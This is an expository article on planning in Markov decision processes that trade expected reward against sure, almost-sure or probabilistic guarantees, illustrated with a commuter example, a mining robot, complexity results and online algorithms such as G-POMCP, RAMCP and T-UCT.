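# Trading expected reward against worst-case and tail risk in Markov decision processes

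## Markov decision processes, averages and guarantees

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a controller that makes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step the controller picks an action, and what happens next is random, with known probabilities. The model dates from the 1950s, and planners have since used it for problems such as inventory management, machine maintenance and traffic routing.

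Planning with an MDP usually means looking for the plan with the best average result. A plan with a high average can still occasionally produce terrible results, because good results offset them. A planner can instead prepare for the worst possible outcome, but the resulting plan tends to do poorly under ordinary conditions. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) looked for strategies that guarantee a minimum result every time and still achieve a good average above that minimum. They called this task beyond worst-case synthesis. Other researchers have studied weaker guarantees, such as a minimum that holds with 95% probability, or a limit on how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes may be on average.

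### States, strategies and payoffs

An MDP has a finite set of states joined by arrows. In some states the controller chooses which arrow to follow, and in the others the arrow is chosen at random with given probabilities. Each arrow has a numerical weight, which can represent a reward, a cost or a duration. Many textbooks instead let the controller choose an action in every state and attach the probabilities to the action, which is equivalent. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, possibly infinite.

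Bruyère and colleagues illustrate the model with a commuter who can cycle, drive or take the train from home to work. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 1 minute to reach the road, then 20 more minutes in light traffic (probability 2/10), 30 in medium traffic (7/10) or 70 in heavy traffic (1/10). Getting to the station takes 2 minutes. With probability 9/10, the train departs and arrives 35 minutes later. With probability 1/10, it is delayed, and the commuter is in the waiting room after 1 minute. From there, the commuter can wait 3 minutes and try the train again, or walk back home in 2 minutes.

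A strategy is the controller's rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far. A memoryless strategy uses only the current state, as in "always take the car" or "take the train and keep waiting for it". A finite-memory strategy also keeps a record with a fixed number of possible values and updates it at each step. An example is "take the train, but after the third delay go home and cycle". The commuter has to count the delays because the waiting room looks the same after each one, and once home has to remember not to set out for the station again. An infinite-memory strategy may keep a record that grows without limit, such as the total reward collected since the start. Any of these strategies can be randomised, meaning that the controller sometimes chooses its next action at random. A strategy that never does this is called pure.

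To compare runs, the planner gives each of them a single number, its payoff. Three payoffs recur in the literature.

- The cost to a target is the sum of the weights up to the first visit to a target state, and infinity if the run never gets there. The commuter's travel time is a cost to a target.
- The discounted sum is $\sum_{t \ge 0} \lambda^t w_t$, where $w_t$ is the weight at step $t$ and the discount factor $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.
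- The mean payoff is the long-run average weight per step, $\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} w_t$.

Discounting gives the early steps the most weight, whereas no finite stretch of a run affects the mean payoff, however low its rewards. The mean payoff is defined as the lower limit of the running average because that average may not converge. For example, if a run's rewards are 0 once, 1 twice, 0 four times, 1 eight times and so on, its running average keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds, so its mean payoff is one third.

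### The same graph against chance and against an opponent

The drawing can also be read as a game. The controller still chooses in its own states, but an opponent who wants the worst result for the controller now picks the outcomes that were random before, so the probabilities no longer matter. The car takes 71 minutes because the opponent picks heavy traffic, and the bicycle still takes 45. A commuter who keeps waiting for the train never gets to work, because the opponent delays every train.

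*Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (Clemente and Raskin, 2015) gives an example with long-run averages. A machine serves short and long tasks, each arriving with probability 1/2. In one configuration, a short task takes 30 units of time and a long task takes 60. If the machine never leaves that configuration, its mean time per task is 45 when tasks arrive at random and 60 when an opponent chooses them, because the opponent always sends long tasks.

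The game is the more general of the two readings, since chance is equivalent to an opponent who follows a fixed randomised strategy. Bruyère and colleagues also allow arrows with probability zero. An opponent may take such an arrow although chance never will, so a modeller can include events that the statistical model of normal behaviour leaves out. Clemente and Raskin exclude these arrows to keep the presentation simple.

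A guarantee against the opponent is a sure guarantee, meaning that it covers every possible run, however improbable. An almost-sure guarantee is weaker and covers a set of runs with total probability one. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin is tossed forever and pays 1 for each head and 0 for each tail. By the law of large numbers, the mean payoff is 1/2 with probability one. But the run in which every toss lands tails is possible, and its mean payoff is 0. That run has probability zero, as does every other individual infinite sequence of tosses. So "the mean payoff exceeds 0.4" holds almost surely but not surely.

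The difference also affects what a controller can achieve. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, consider a controller that may toss a coin any number of times, wins as soon as heads comes up, and must not go on tossing for ever. A controller that tosses until it sees heads wins with probability one and breaks the rule only on the run that is all tails. This strategy is acceptable if the rule has to hold almost surely. If the rule has to hold surely, the controller must stop on the all-tails run as well, say after $N$ tosses, and then it wins with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. This probability can be made arbitrarily close to one but never reaches it, so a best strategy need not exist under a sure requirement.

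For deadlines, sure and almost-sure guarantees are mostly equivalent. A commuter with a one-hour deadline misses it after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of events that chance can produce has a positive probability. Unless the model contains zero-probability transitions, a strategy that meets a deadline with probability one therefore meets it on every run. The two guarantees can differ when only an infinite run can violate the requirement, as with a mean payoff or the requirement to reach work eventually.

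### Two thresholds

The beyond worst-case (BWC) problem has two numbers in it, a guarantee $\mu$ and an expectation $\nu$. Write $f$ for the payoff, with higher values better. The problem is to decide whether the controller has a strategy $\sigma$ such that

1. $f(\rho) > \mu$ for every run $\rho$ that can occur under $\sigma$, whatever the opponent does, and
2. $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[f] > \nu$ when chance follows its stated probabilities,

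and to construct such a strategy if there is one. A single strategy has to meet both conditions, without knowing whether it faces chance or the opponent. For costs, where lower is better, both inequalities turn round. Bruyère and colleagues restrict $\sigma$ to finite memory, since an engineer can build only that kind of controller. They use strict inequalities because some thresholds resemble the value 1 in the coin game: strategies come arbitrarily close without reaching them.

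Clemente and Raskin's beyond almost-sure (BAS) problem relaxes the first condition to $\mathbb{P}_\sigma[f > \mu] = 1$ and keeps the second. If no arrow has probability zero, every solution of a BWC problem also solves the BAS problem with the same thresholds.

The problem differs from the ordinary worst-case problem only when $\nu > \mu$. If every run has a payoff above $\mu$, the average over runs is also above $\mu$, whatever the probabilities are. The second condition therefore holds automatically when $\nu \le \mu$.

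The commuter needs a guarantee of arriving within 60 minutes, in time for a meeting. The table compares four strategies. Bruyère and colleagues give the mean travel times for the car, the bicycle, and the train with the bicycle in reserve; the other entries follow from the same probabilities.

| Strategy | Mean (minutes) | Slowest run | Variance | Chance of exceeding 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
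| Car | 33 | 71 | 176 | 1 in 10 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 0 | none |
| Train, waiting as long as it takes | 37.44 | never arrives | 1.98 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Train, then bicycle after three delays | 37.45 | 58 | 2.25 | none |

With thresholds of 60 minutes for the slowest run and 38 for the mean, only the strategy in the last row solves the BWC problem, and it is the only one of the four that needs memory. In this kind of problem, a memoryless strategy is enough to get the best mean or the best worst case alone, but combining the two requirements makes counting necessary.

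The table also shows how BWC differs from two older ways of handling risk. One is to penalise variance, the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean. Waiting for the train as long as it takes has both a lower mean and a lower variance than falling back on the bicycle, so a planner who trades mean against variance will prefer it at any exchange rate between the two. A heavy enough penalty will make the planner choose the bicycle from the start, but no penalty leads to the strategy in the last row. Variance measures only spread, which can be very small even when a strategy includes a run that never ends.

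Another approach is to make bad outcomes improbable. A requirement to arrive on time with probability 90% admits the car. Raising the figure to 99.999% excludes the car but still admits endless waiting. As Bruyère and colleagues point out, strategies of this type keep the probability of bad behaviour low without ruling it out, and they do not by themselves secure a good expectation either. (Conditional value-at-risk, the mean outcome over the worst fraction of runs, lies between these approaches, since it takes account of how bad the bad outcomes are.)

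One late arrival in a million is surely not worth avoiding for a meeting, so a sensible commuter might well wait for the train. The sure guarantee is more appealing when a single failure is intolerable or when people don't fully trust the probabilities. If trains were delayed half the time, the commuter who waits would take more than an hour on about 1.6% of mornings, while the commuter with the bicycle in reserve would still never need more than 58 minutes.

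### How hard the two halves are

Computer scientists grade problems by how the computing time grows with the length of the input.

- P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
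- A pseudo-polynomial algorithm takes time polynomial in the numbers themselves and not in their count of digits, so that a weight of 1,000,000 counts as a million and not as seven.

Whether P equals NP is still open. On 7 October 2026, the morning after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that none of them brought that question closer to an answer (Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*).

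The expectation half of the BWC problem is easy on its own. Linear programming finds the best expected mean payoff of an MDP in polynomial time, and a memoryless strategy achieves it. The same is true of the expected cost to a target. The worst-case half for the cost to a target can also be solved in polynomial time if all weights are positive, because cycles then only add cost and the controller needs to consider only paths that never repeat a state.

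Worst-case mean payoff is the hard case. Without the probabilities, the problem becomes a mean-payoff game, in which two players move a token forever along the weighted, directed edges of a graph, one trying to raise the long-run average weight and the other to lower it. Both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless. When both use such strategies, the token eventually repeats a single cycle, and the value of the game is the average weight on that cycle.

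This is why the decision problem, whether the controller can secure more than $\mu$, lies in both NP and coNP. If the answer is "yes", an optimal memoryless strategy for the controller is a certificate. Once that strategy is fixed, the opponent's best reply can be checked in polynomial time by finding the cycle with the smallest average weight. If the answer is "no", an optimal strategy for the opponent is a certificate in the same way. A problem in both classes is unlikely to be NP-complete, since NP and coNP would then be equal, and most such problems have eventually turned out to be in P.

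In the mid-1990s, Zwick and Paterson placed the problem in NP and coNP in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*. They also gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm and asked whether a polynomial one exists. The best worst-case running time has improved surprisingly little in the thirty years since. In *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, Ohlmann (2026) reported in March 2026 that no known deterministic algorithm runs in even subexponential time, although some randomised ones do.

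That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released a set of manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model. One group of them, listed as family 104 in Fortnow's catalogue of the release, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), gives quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. A quasipolynomial running time, such as $n^{(\log n)^2}$, eventually outgrows every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential like $2^n$, or even $2^{\sqrt{n}}$.

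In the same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached a quasipolynomial bound by a different route in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. In a discounted game, the value of each state depends on the values of its successors. Recomputing every state's value from a guess gives a new guess, and the true values are the operation's fixed point, the only guess it leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. Repeating the operation therefore approaches the true values, but it can take exponentially many rounds when the discount factor is very close to 1, and mean-payoff games lead to such factors.

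Soleymani and Farina instead enclose the fixed point in a cube with one dimension per state. For each dimension, their algorithm finds which of the two opposite faces it can safely move inwards by an eighth of the cube's width, so each pass leaves a cube seven eighths as wide. With $d$ dimensions and the usual accuracy requirements, the running time is $\exp(O(\log^3 d))$, compared with the best earlier bound of $\exp(O(\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 d))$. The method covers both deterministic games and games with chance moves.

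None of this shows that mean-payoff games are in P. Dorfman and Zwick added a note to *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) saying that OpenAI's algorithm is not yet polynomial, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports no polynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with discounted, mean-payoff or parity objectives. The closest result so far is in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), which gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, on average and with high probability, after small random changes to the weights. Hard instances, if any exist, must therefore depend on finely tuned weights.

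Anyone who wants a controller needs a strategy as well as the values. Dorfman and Zwick prove that, even given the exact worst-case value of every state in a mean-payoff game, finding strategies that achieve those values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. In a discounted MDP, by contrast, one can compute an optimal strategy from the values in linear time.

The worst-case game determines how hard BWC planning with mean payoffs is. Every BWC problem contains a mean-payoff game, so a polynomial-time algorithm for BWC would also solve those games in polynomial time. The algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues calls a mean-payoff game solver only polynomially many times, so the quasipolynomial bound of October 2026 for these games applies to it too.

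## Deadlines and discounted rewards: tracking the remaining budget

BWC planning is simplest when the payoff is the cost of reaching a target, such as the commuter's travel time. The controller tracks the cost so far. Given that total, the planner deletes every action that would leave no guaranteed way to stay within the limit, then minimises the expected cost over the remaining actions, as in any MDP. With some changes, the method also works for discounted rewards, and even for a controller that cannot see which state it is in.

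### The commuter's safe choices

Suppose that the commuter must reach work within 60 minutes. The planner first needs the worst-case value $W(s)$ of each place $s$, which is the shortest time within which the commuter can be certain to arrive from there. At work it is 0. Where the commuter chooses the next move,

$$W(s) = \min_{s'} \left[ w(s,s') + W(s') \right],$$

and where chance decides, the same equation holds with a maximum in place of the minimum. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, compute such values by dynamic programming. They start with infinity everywhere except at the target and apply the equations once for each state in the model. Further rounds would change nothing, because a cautious controller never returns to a state.

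In the commuting example, $W$ is 45 minutes from home (cycling), 47 from the waiting room (walking home, then cycling) and 48 from the station, where the worst event is a delay. Once the commuter is in the car, $W$ is 70 minutes.

After $v$ minutes, a move of weight $w$ to $s'$ is safe if $v + w + W(s') \le 60$. The car is therefore never safe. Setting out for the train is safe during the first 10 minutes, and waiting for another train is safe during the first 9. The commuter is in the waiting room after 3 minutes if there has been one delay, after 7 if there have been two, and after 11 if there have been three. So the commuter can wait after each of the first two delays but must go home after the third.

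The planner now works backwards through the safe choices to find the best average.

- After the third delay, the commuter needs exactly 47 more minutes.
- At the station for the third attempt, the expected remaining time is $0.9 \times 35 + 0.1 \times (1 + 47) = 36.3$ minutes.
- After the second delay, waiting therefore takes 39.3 minutes on average, compared with 47 for going home to cycle. Going home and setting out for the train again would also be safe at this point, but it takes 40.3.
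- After the first delay, the same calculation gives 38.53 minutes for waiting.
- From home, taking the train gives 37.453 minutes, against 45 for the bicycle.

The result is the strategy of Bruyère and colleagues that switches to the bicycle after three delays.

The same procedure works for any other limit. The averages 45, 37.45 and 33 in the table come from Bruyère and colleagues. The other two averages, and the pairing of limits with strategies, are calculated from their weights.

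| Limit (minutes) | Best strategy that never exceeds it | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Bicycle | 45 |
| 50 | Train once, then bicycle | 38.3 |
| 54 | Train up to twice, then bicycle | 37.53 |
| 58 | Train up to three times, then bicycle | 37.45 |
| 71 | Car | 33 |

The average falls in steps because it changes only when another attempt or the car becomes safe. The first five minutes of slack lower the average by 6.7 minutes. After that, each extra attempt needs four more minutes of slack and saves a tenth as much as the one before. A fourth attempt becomes safe at a limit of 62 minutes and saves less than half a second. At 71 minutes the car becomes safe and the average drops by more than four minutes, so someone who tried only limits up to 70 might wrongly conclude that there was nothing left to gain.

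### The general algorithm

For an arbitrary MDP, Bruyère and colleagues build a larger graph whose states are pairs $(s, v)$ of an original state and the cost so far. An arrow of weight $w$ from $s$ to $s'$ becomes an arrow from $(s, v)$ to $(s', v + w)$. Their cost limit $\mu$ is strict, so all costs of $\mu$ or more share a single "too late" value, which keeps the graph finite. The controller's new targets are the copies of the old targets with cost below $\mu$.

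The algorithm then keeps only the pairs from which the controller can guarantee reaching a new target. Randour and colleagues describe this step as repeatedly removing every action that could lead to a pair with no actions left, until nothing changes. The remaining graph contains exactly the strategies that meet the limit, so the deletions cannot exclude the best solution. Linear programming then finds the lowest average, which the planner compares with the threshold $\nu$.

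In the larger graph, the best strategy is memoryless, because the waiting room after 7 minutes and the waiting room after 11 minutes are now different states. In the original model, the controller has to remember the cost so far, which takes at most $\mu$ different values, and even infinite memory would not let it do better.

The drawback is the size of the graph, which has $\mu + 1$ copies of each state, so the running time is only pseudo-polynomial. An hour measured in minutes requires about 60 copies of each state, which is manageable, but the same hour measured in milliseconds requires about 3.6 million.

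Bruyère and colleagues show with a family of three-state games that the controller sometimes needs this much memory. In these games, the controller can take a sure route to the target at a cost of $\mu/2$, rounded down, or a gamble that costs 2 and reaches the target with probability 1/2, otherwise returning it to the start. With $\mu = 13$, the sure route costs 6. If the controller gambles at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 times before taking the sure route, the average cost is 6, 5, 4.5 or 4.25, respectively. A fourth gamble could bring the total to 14, which is over the limit. With $\mu = 1{,}000{,}001$, the best strategy gambles up to 250,000 times, so the controller has to count that far although the limit has only seven digits.

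This lower bound applies only to exact optima. In the large game, a controller that stopped after 50 gambles would average less than a billionth above the optimum. A planner who accepts a tiny loss can use a much smaller counter in this family.

### Why deadlines are hard

Testing whether an action is safe takes polynomial time, because it requires only the values $W$. Optimizing the expectation is harder, because random transitions can bring the controller to the same state with exponentially many different accumulated costs, and the best action may depend on the accumulated cost.

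Bruyère and colleagues use this to prove that the BWC problem for deadlines is NP-hard, by reduction from the Kth largest subset problem. Given a set of $n$ items with whole-number sizes, and two numbers $K$ and $L$, that problem is to decide whether at least $K$ subsets have a total size of at most $L$. They build an MDP in two parts.

1. Chance goes through the items and includes each one with probability 1/2, so all $2^n$ subsets are equally likely. Including an item of size $h$ costs $(n+1)h$, and leaving it out costs 1. The ones add up to at most $n$, too little to blur the sizes, so the cost so far reveals whether the subset's total size is at most $L$.
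2. The controller then picks one of two branches. The cheap branch normally costs 2, but it contains an arrow of probability zero that an opponent could take, and this arrow is just long enough to break the deadline if the subset was too large. The expensive branch is always safe.

With $L = 8$ and items of sizes 3, 5 and 6, including the items costs 12, 20 and 24 respectively. The subset {3, 5}, with total size 8, leads to a cost of 33, and {3, 6}, with total size 9, leads to a cost of 37. Five of the eight subsets, including the empty one, fall below the threshold of 35, and for those the controller can take the lower-cost branch.

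The best safe strategy takes the low-cost branch exactly when the subset is small enough, so its average depends on how many small subsets there are. Bruyère and colleagues choose $\nu$ so that the average is below $\nu$ if and only if there are at least $K$ such subsets. An algorithm for BWC planning would therefore solve the subset problem. The construction uses numbers exponentially large in $n$, although they have only polynomially many digits. The numbers must be this large because the budget algorithm runs in polynomial time when they are small.

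The problem is probably harder than anything in NP. A natural certificate for a "yes" would be a list of $K$ small subsets, but $K$ can be exponentially large. *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* (Haase and Kiefer, 2015) makes this precise with the class PP. A problem is in PP if some polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. This probability can be so close to 1/2 that running the algorithm a few times does not settle the answer.

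Haase and Kiefer show that the subset problem is in PP by picking a random subset and checking its total. To show that it is as hard as anything in PP, they start from counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is equivalent to counting the subsets whose total is exactly some number $T$. That count is the number of subsets with total at most $T$ minus the number with total at most $T - 1$, and a binary search over $K$ finds both.

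By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to answers for PP problems could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that begins with P, NP and coNP. If the subset problem were in NP, the hierarchy would collapse to a level just above NP, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. Because of the reduction, the same collapse would follow if BWC planning with deadlines were in NP.

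Deadline problems with only a worst-case requirement are in P and are easier than the corresponding mean-payoff problems. Adding a requirement on the expectation makes deadline problems PP-hard, but makes mean-payoff problems at most polynomially harder.

Planning is also no easier when the deadline only has to be met with a stated probability, rather than with certainty. Randour and colleagues solve this problem on the same graph of pairs by maximising the probability of reaching a target in time. They report that the problem is hard for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains PP.

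### Discounted rewards

Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, apply the budget idea to discounted sums. The controller must now collect at least $t$ on every run, so the budget is the amount still missing. Suppose that the first step pays $r_0$. The rest of the run has to supply $t - r_0$, but its rewards count for only $\lambda$ times as much as they would if the run began at the second step. Measured from there, the missing amount is $(t - r_0)/\lambda$. In general,

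$$b_0 = t, \qquad b_{k+1} = \frac{b_k - r_k}{\lambda}.$$

If the controller earns nothing, its shortfall therefore grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a shortfall of 10 becomes 11.1 after one step and almost 29 after ten.

Let $V(s)$ be the largest discounted sum the controller can guarantee from state $s$ against an opponent. An action with reward $r$ is allowed if $r + \lambda V(s') \ge b_k$ for every state $s'$ it can lead to. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a strategy meets the guarantee if and only if it uses only allowed actions.

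A discounted budget can take infinitely many values, whereas the cost of a journey with a deadline is a whole number below the limit. With $\lambda = 2/3$, for instance, each step multiplies the budget by 3/2, so its denominator can keep doubling and the graph of pairs may be infinite. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid building this graph by planning online, with an algorithm that works out only the next action each time the controller has to move.

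### When the controller cannot see the state

Their setting is also more general than an MDP because the controller does not see the state. In this partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only an observation that depends on the state. The controller usually maintains a belief, which is a probability for each state given everything it has seen so far. Its current belief is all it needs to know to maximise an expected discounted sum.

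With a guarantee, the belief alone is no longer enough to choose an action. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a robot mining ore that is type 1 with probability 9/10 and type 2 with probability 1/10. Successful mining pays 100, and $\lambda = 1/2$. The robot has three options. It can use a mode made for one type, which permanently rules out success if the ore is the other type. It can use a safe mode, which works with probability 3/5 and otherwise changes nothing. It can also spend a step on a sensor that identifies the ore. The figures in the table come from their formulas.

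| Strategy | Guaranteed payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on type 1 at once | 0 | 45 |
| Use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |
| Safe mode once, then the sensor | 12.5 | 35 |
| Safe mode up to twice, then the sensor | 6.25 | 37 |
| Safe mode up to three times, then the sensor | 3.125 | 37.4 |

For a guarantee of 5, the best choice is to try the safe mode up to twice. The budget starts at 5 and doubles with every failure, to 10 and then 20. If the safe mode fails, the robot can still guarantee 25 from the next step, which is worth 12.5 now. The safe mode is therefore allowed at budgets of 5 and 10 but not at 20, where the robot can still use the sensor, which guarantees 25. The safe mode fails equally often on both types, so a failure doesn't change the robot's belief, and when to stop depends only on the budget.

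Computing the guaranteed values is easier than maintaining beliefs, because a worst case does not depend on probabilities. The planner only has to track the set of states that are still possible. These sets are the positions of a discounted game against an opponent who picks the observations. There can be exponentially many sets, but often far fewer occur in practice. The planner solves the game by repeatedly approximating its values from below, with rewards shifted so that none is negative. Stopping early preserves the guarantee, because values that are too low only make the planner forbid more actions than necessary.

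The method assumes that the controller observes the rewards it receives. Without this assumption, finding the exact values is at least as hard as the target discounted sum problem, which Chatterjee and colleagues describe as a long-standing open problem in automata theory. The values can still be estimated from below.

To optimize the expected payoff, G-POMCP modifies POMCP, a planning algorithm that simulates many possible futures from the current belief and stores their average payoffs in a search tree. G-POMCP also stores the set of possible states and the remaining budget at each node, and it considers only allowed actions, both in the simulations and in the real run. Like POMCP, it approximates the belief by sampling, but it updates the set of possible states exactly. A bad approximation of the belief can therefore lower the average payoff but cannot break the guarantee.

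They tested it on the mining robot and on two standard problems. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor, and in Hallway, a robot moves through a grid of walls and traps.

- On the mining robot, the mean was about 44.7 with no effective guarantee, about 36 for guarantees between 1 and 12, and 25 above 12.5, in good agreement with the exact values.
- On RockSample, the mean stayed near 15.7 for guarantees from 0 to 6 and dropped to 11.3 for guarantees above 6.5.
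- On Hallway, it declined steadily, from about 7,137 with a guarantee of 0 to about 6,161 with a guarantee of 5,150. Here the robot gave up 14% of its mean for a floor at more than two thirds of it.

The Hallway averages come from only 20 runs per guarantee, compared with at least 100 for RockSample and 1,000 for the mining robot. The largest RockSample model, with 10,207 states, took 184 seconds to prepare and then about 0.8 seconds per decision. A Hallway model with 2,039 states took 2 seconds to prepare and then 1.3 seconds per decision. These models are small by robotics standards, but the tests show that preparation can finish within minutes despite its exponential bound.

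### Allowing a small probability of failure

A sure guarantee is of little use if every worthwhile action has some small chance of going wrong. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires a payoff of at least $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and maximises the expected payoff subject to that constraint. The controller now has two budgets, the payoff it still needs and the probability of failure it may still use up. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) classes both POMDP papers as discounted-sum versions of the beyond worst-case line of work.

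Randomising can gain the controller a lot when some risk is permitted, but nothing when the guarantee must be sure, because then every action it might pick has to be safe. Suppose one action always pays 10, and another pays 200 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The payoff must be at least 10 with probability at least 90%. A controller that does not randomise has to take the first action and gets 10. One that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two fails with probability 10% and gets 85 on average.

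An online planner has explored only part of the tree of possible futures, so it has to estimate the risk. An earlier algorithm, RAO\*, starts from an optimistic estimate for unexplored branches. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a permitted risk of 2/3 in which RAO\*, stopped early, estimates a plan's risk at 1/4 when it is at least 3/4. Their algorithm, RAMCP, counts every unexplored branch as a failure, so its estimate of the lowest achievable risk starts at 1 and falls as the simulations find histories that reach $\tau$.

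RAMCP keeps those successful histories in a separate tree with exact probabilities. A linear program over this tree finds the randomised choice of action with the highest expected reward within the permitted risk. The solution also specifies how much risk remains after each possible observation, which becomes the limit for the next step. If the estimated risk is above $\alpha$, the algorithm minimises risk instead and can report that it has no plan that meets the requirement.

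The test domain was a Hallway in which a robot attempts tasks that can go well or badly. The algorithm had 5 seconds for the first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one, and each result is an average over 1,000 runs. Tighter risk limits mostly lowered the mean payoff, with some exceptions that Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to the short search times. Allowing randomised strategies raised the mean payoff from 645.0 to 1,166.8 in a model with 67,584 states and a permitted risk of 41%, and from 107.5 to 695.8 in a model with 7,680 states and a permitted risk of 30%.

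It is less clear how far RAMCP's risk figures can be trusted. A theorem in the 2018 paper bounds the probability of ending below $\tau$ by the larger of $\alpha$ and the risk estimate after the first search. But Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, write that RAMCP updates its risk limit in an unsound way and can break the constraint even when the part of the tree it has explored contains a safe strategy. Petr Novotný co-wrote both papers, so this criticism is unlikely to be a misreading. It would be unwise to rely on the theorem without checking the update rule.

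Kurečka and colleagues also object that RAMCP considers risk only when it picks an action, not while it searches. It may then spend most of its simulations on futures that would exceed the budget. Their algorithm, T-UCT, estimates a curve of achievable combinations of expected cost and expected reward at each node of the tree. If the budget $\Delta$ lies between the costs $c_l$ and $c_h$ of two neighbouring corners of the curve, the controller takes the action belonging to the higher-cost corner with probability $(\Delta - c_l)/(c_h - c_l)$ and the other action otherwise, so that the expected cost exactly matches the budget. The search follows the same rule, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

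The controller must update its budget carefully because all chance outcomes share it. A 50-50 gamble that costs 20 if lost adds 10 to the strategy's expected cost, whether or not the controller wins. A controller that started with a budget of 10 and won the gamble therefore cannot treat those 10 as unspent. In tests by Kurečka and colleagues, which included a model of an autonomous vehicle in Manhattan, T-UCT clearly outperformed the earlier methods.

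T-UCT limits an expected cost, which does not by itself limit the probability that a run's payoff ends below $\tau$. To limit that probability, the modeller can add the payoff so far to the state, as in the graph of pairs for deadlines, and assign a cost of 1 only to runs that end below $\tau$. The expected cost then equals the probability of ending below $\tau$.

Another successor, RAlph, handles larger models but lacks formal guarantees. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) present it in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*. RAlph limits the probability of entering a failure state. It learns to predict payoff and risk from experience, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and uses these predictions where its search tree ends. It handled models with up to about 6.5 million states and scaled much better than RAMCP. Brázdil and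 colleagues also cite an exact method with formal guarantees, whose largest reported test had 752 states. They recommend that method where guarantees matter more than size, because how well RAlph keeps to its risk limit depends on the accuracy of its learned predictions. Unlike RAMCP, both RAlph and T-UCT assume that the controller can see the state.

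## Long-run averages: where to settle and how to repair losses

The budget method does not carry over to mean payoffs. With a deadline, the planner can delete unsafe actions in advance because costs already incurred cannot be undone. A mean payoff does not depend on any finite stretch of a run, so the controller can recover from any single loss as long as it does not keep losing for ever. As Bruyère and colleagues point out, no obvious finite graph contains exactly the strategies that meet the guarantee. Their algorithm first works out which part of the MDP the controller should end up in, and then how the controller should make up for bad luck once it is there.

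### End components

An end component is a set of states in which the controller can stay forever when transitions are chosen at random.

1. From every state in the set, the controller can reach every other one without leaving the set, using only its own arrows and arrows with positive probability.
2. No arrow with positive probability leads from a random state in the set to a state outside it.

The controller's own states may have exits, since it need not use them.

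Under any strategy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Suppose a run keeps returning to a random state that moves to a state t with probability 1/100. With probability one, the run makes this move infinitely often, so it also visits t infinitely often. A run can therefore settle only in a set that no random transition leaves.

A run's mean payoff does not depend on how the run reached the place where it settles, so the expected mean payoff depends only on where runs settle, how likely each place is, and the average reward there. Within a component, the best expected average is the same from every state, because the controller can reach the most rewarding part with probability one and the steps taken to get there don't affect the long-run average.

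Bruyère and colleagues illustrate this with a game with three main end components, here called A, B and C. In each, the controller can play a risky two-step round with two equally likely results. B and C also offer a safer alternative. The values in the table follow from the components' weights.

| Component | Risky round pays | Alternative | Best expected average per step | Average the controller can guarantee inside |
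|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 or −1 | none | 4 | −1/2 |
| B | 13 or −1 | a round of two steps that pays 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| C | 9 or −1 | a round of two steps that pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

### Winning and losing components

Suppose that the mean payoff must be above 0 on every run, even if an opponent chooses among the transitions that have positive probability. An end component is winning if, from each of its states, the controller can secure an average above 0 against this opponent without leaving the component. B and C are winning. A has the highest expected mean payoff, but it is losing because the opponent could make every round there give a payoff of −1.

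A controller with finite memory must eventually leave A. If it had a positive chance of staying for ever, then at some point its memory and the current state would form a combination from which it never leaves, whatever chance does. From there, an endless series of −1s is possible. That run has probability zero, but a sure guarantee covers it too. Every finite-memory strategy that meets the guarantee therefore settles in a winning component with probability one. (A controller with unbounded memory escapes this argument and can sometimes profit from a losing component.)

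With a guarantee of 0, the best average in this game is 3, not 4. It stays at 3 for any guarantee from −1/2 up to just below 1/2. From 1/2 to just below 1, only C is winning and the best average is 2. No strategy guarantees more than 1.

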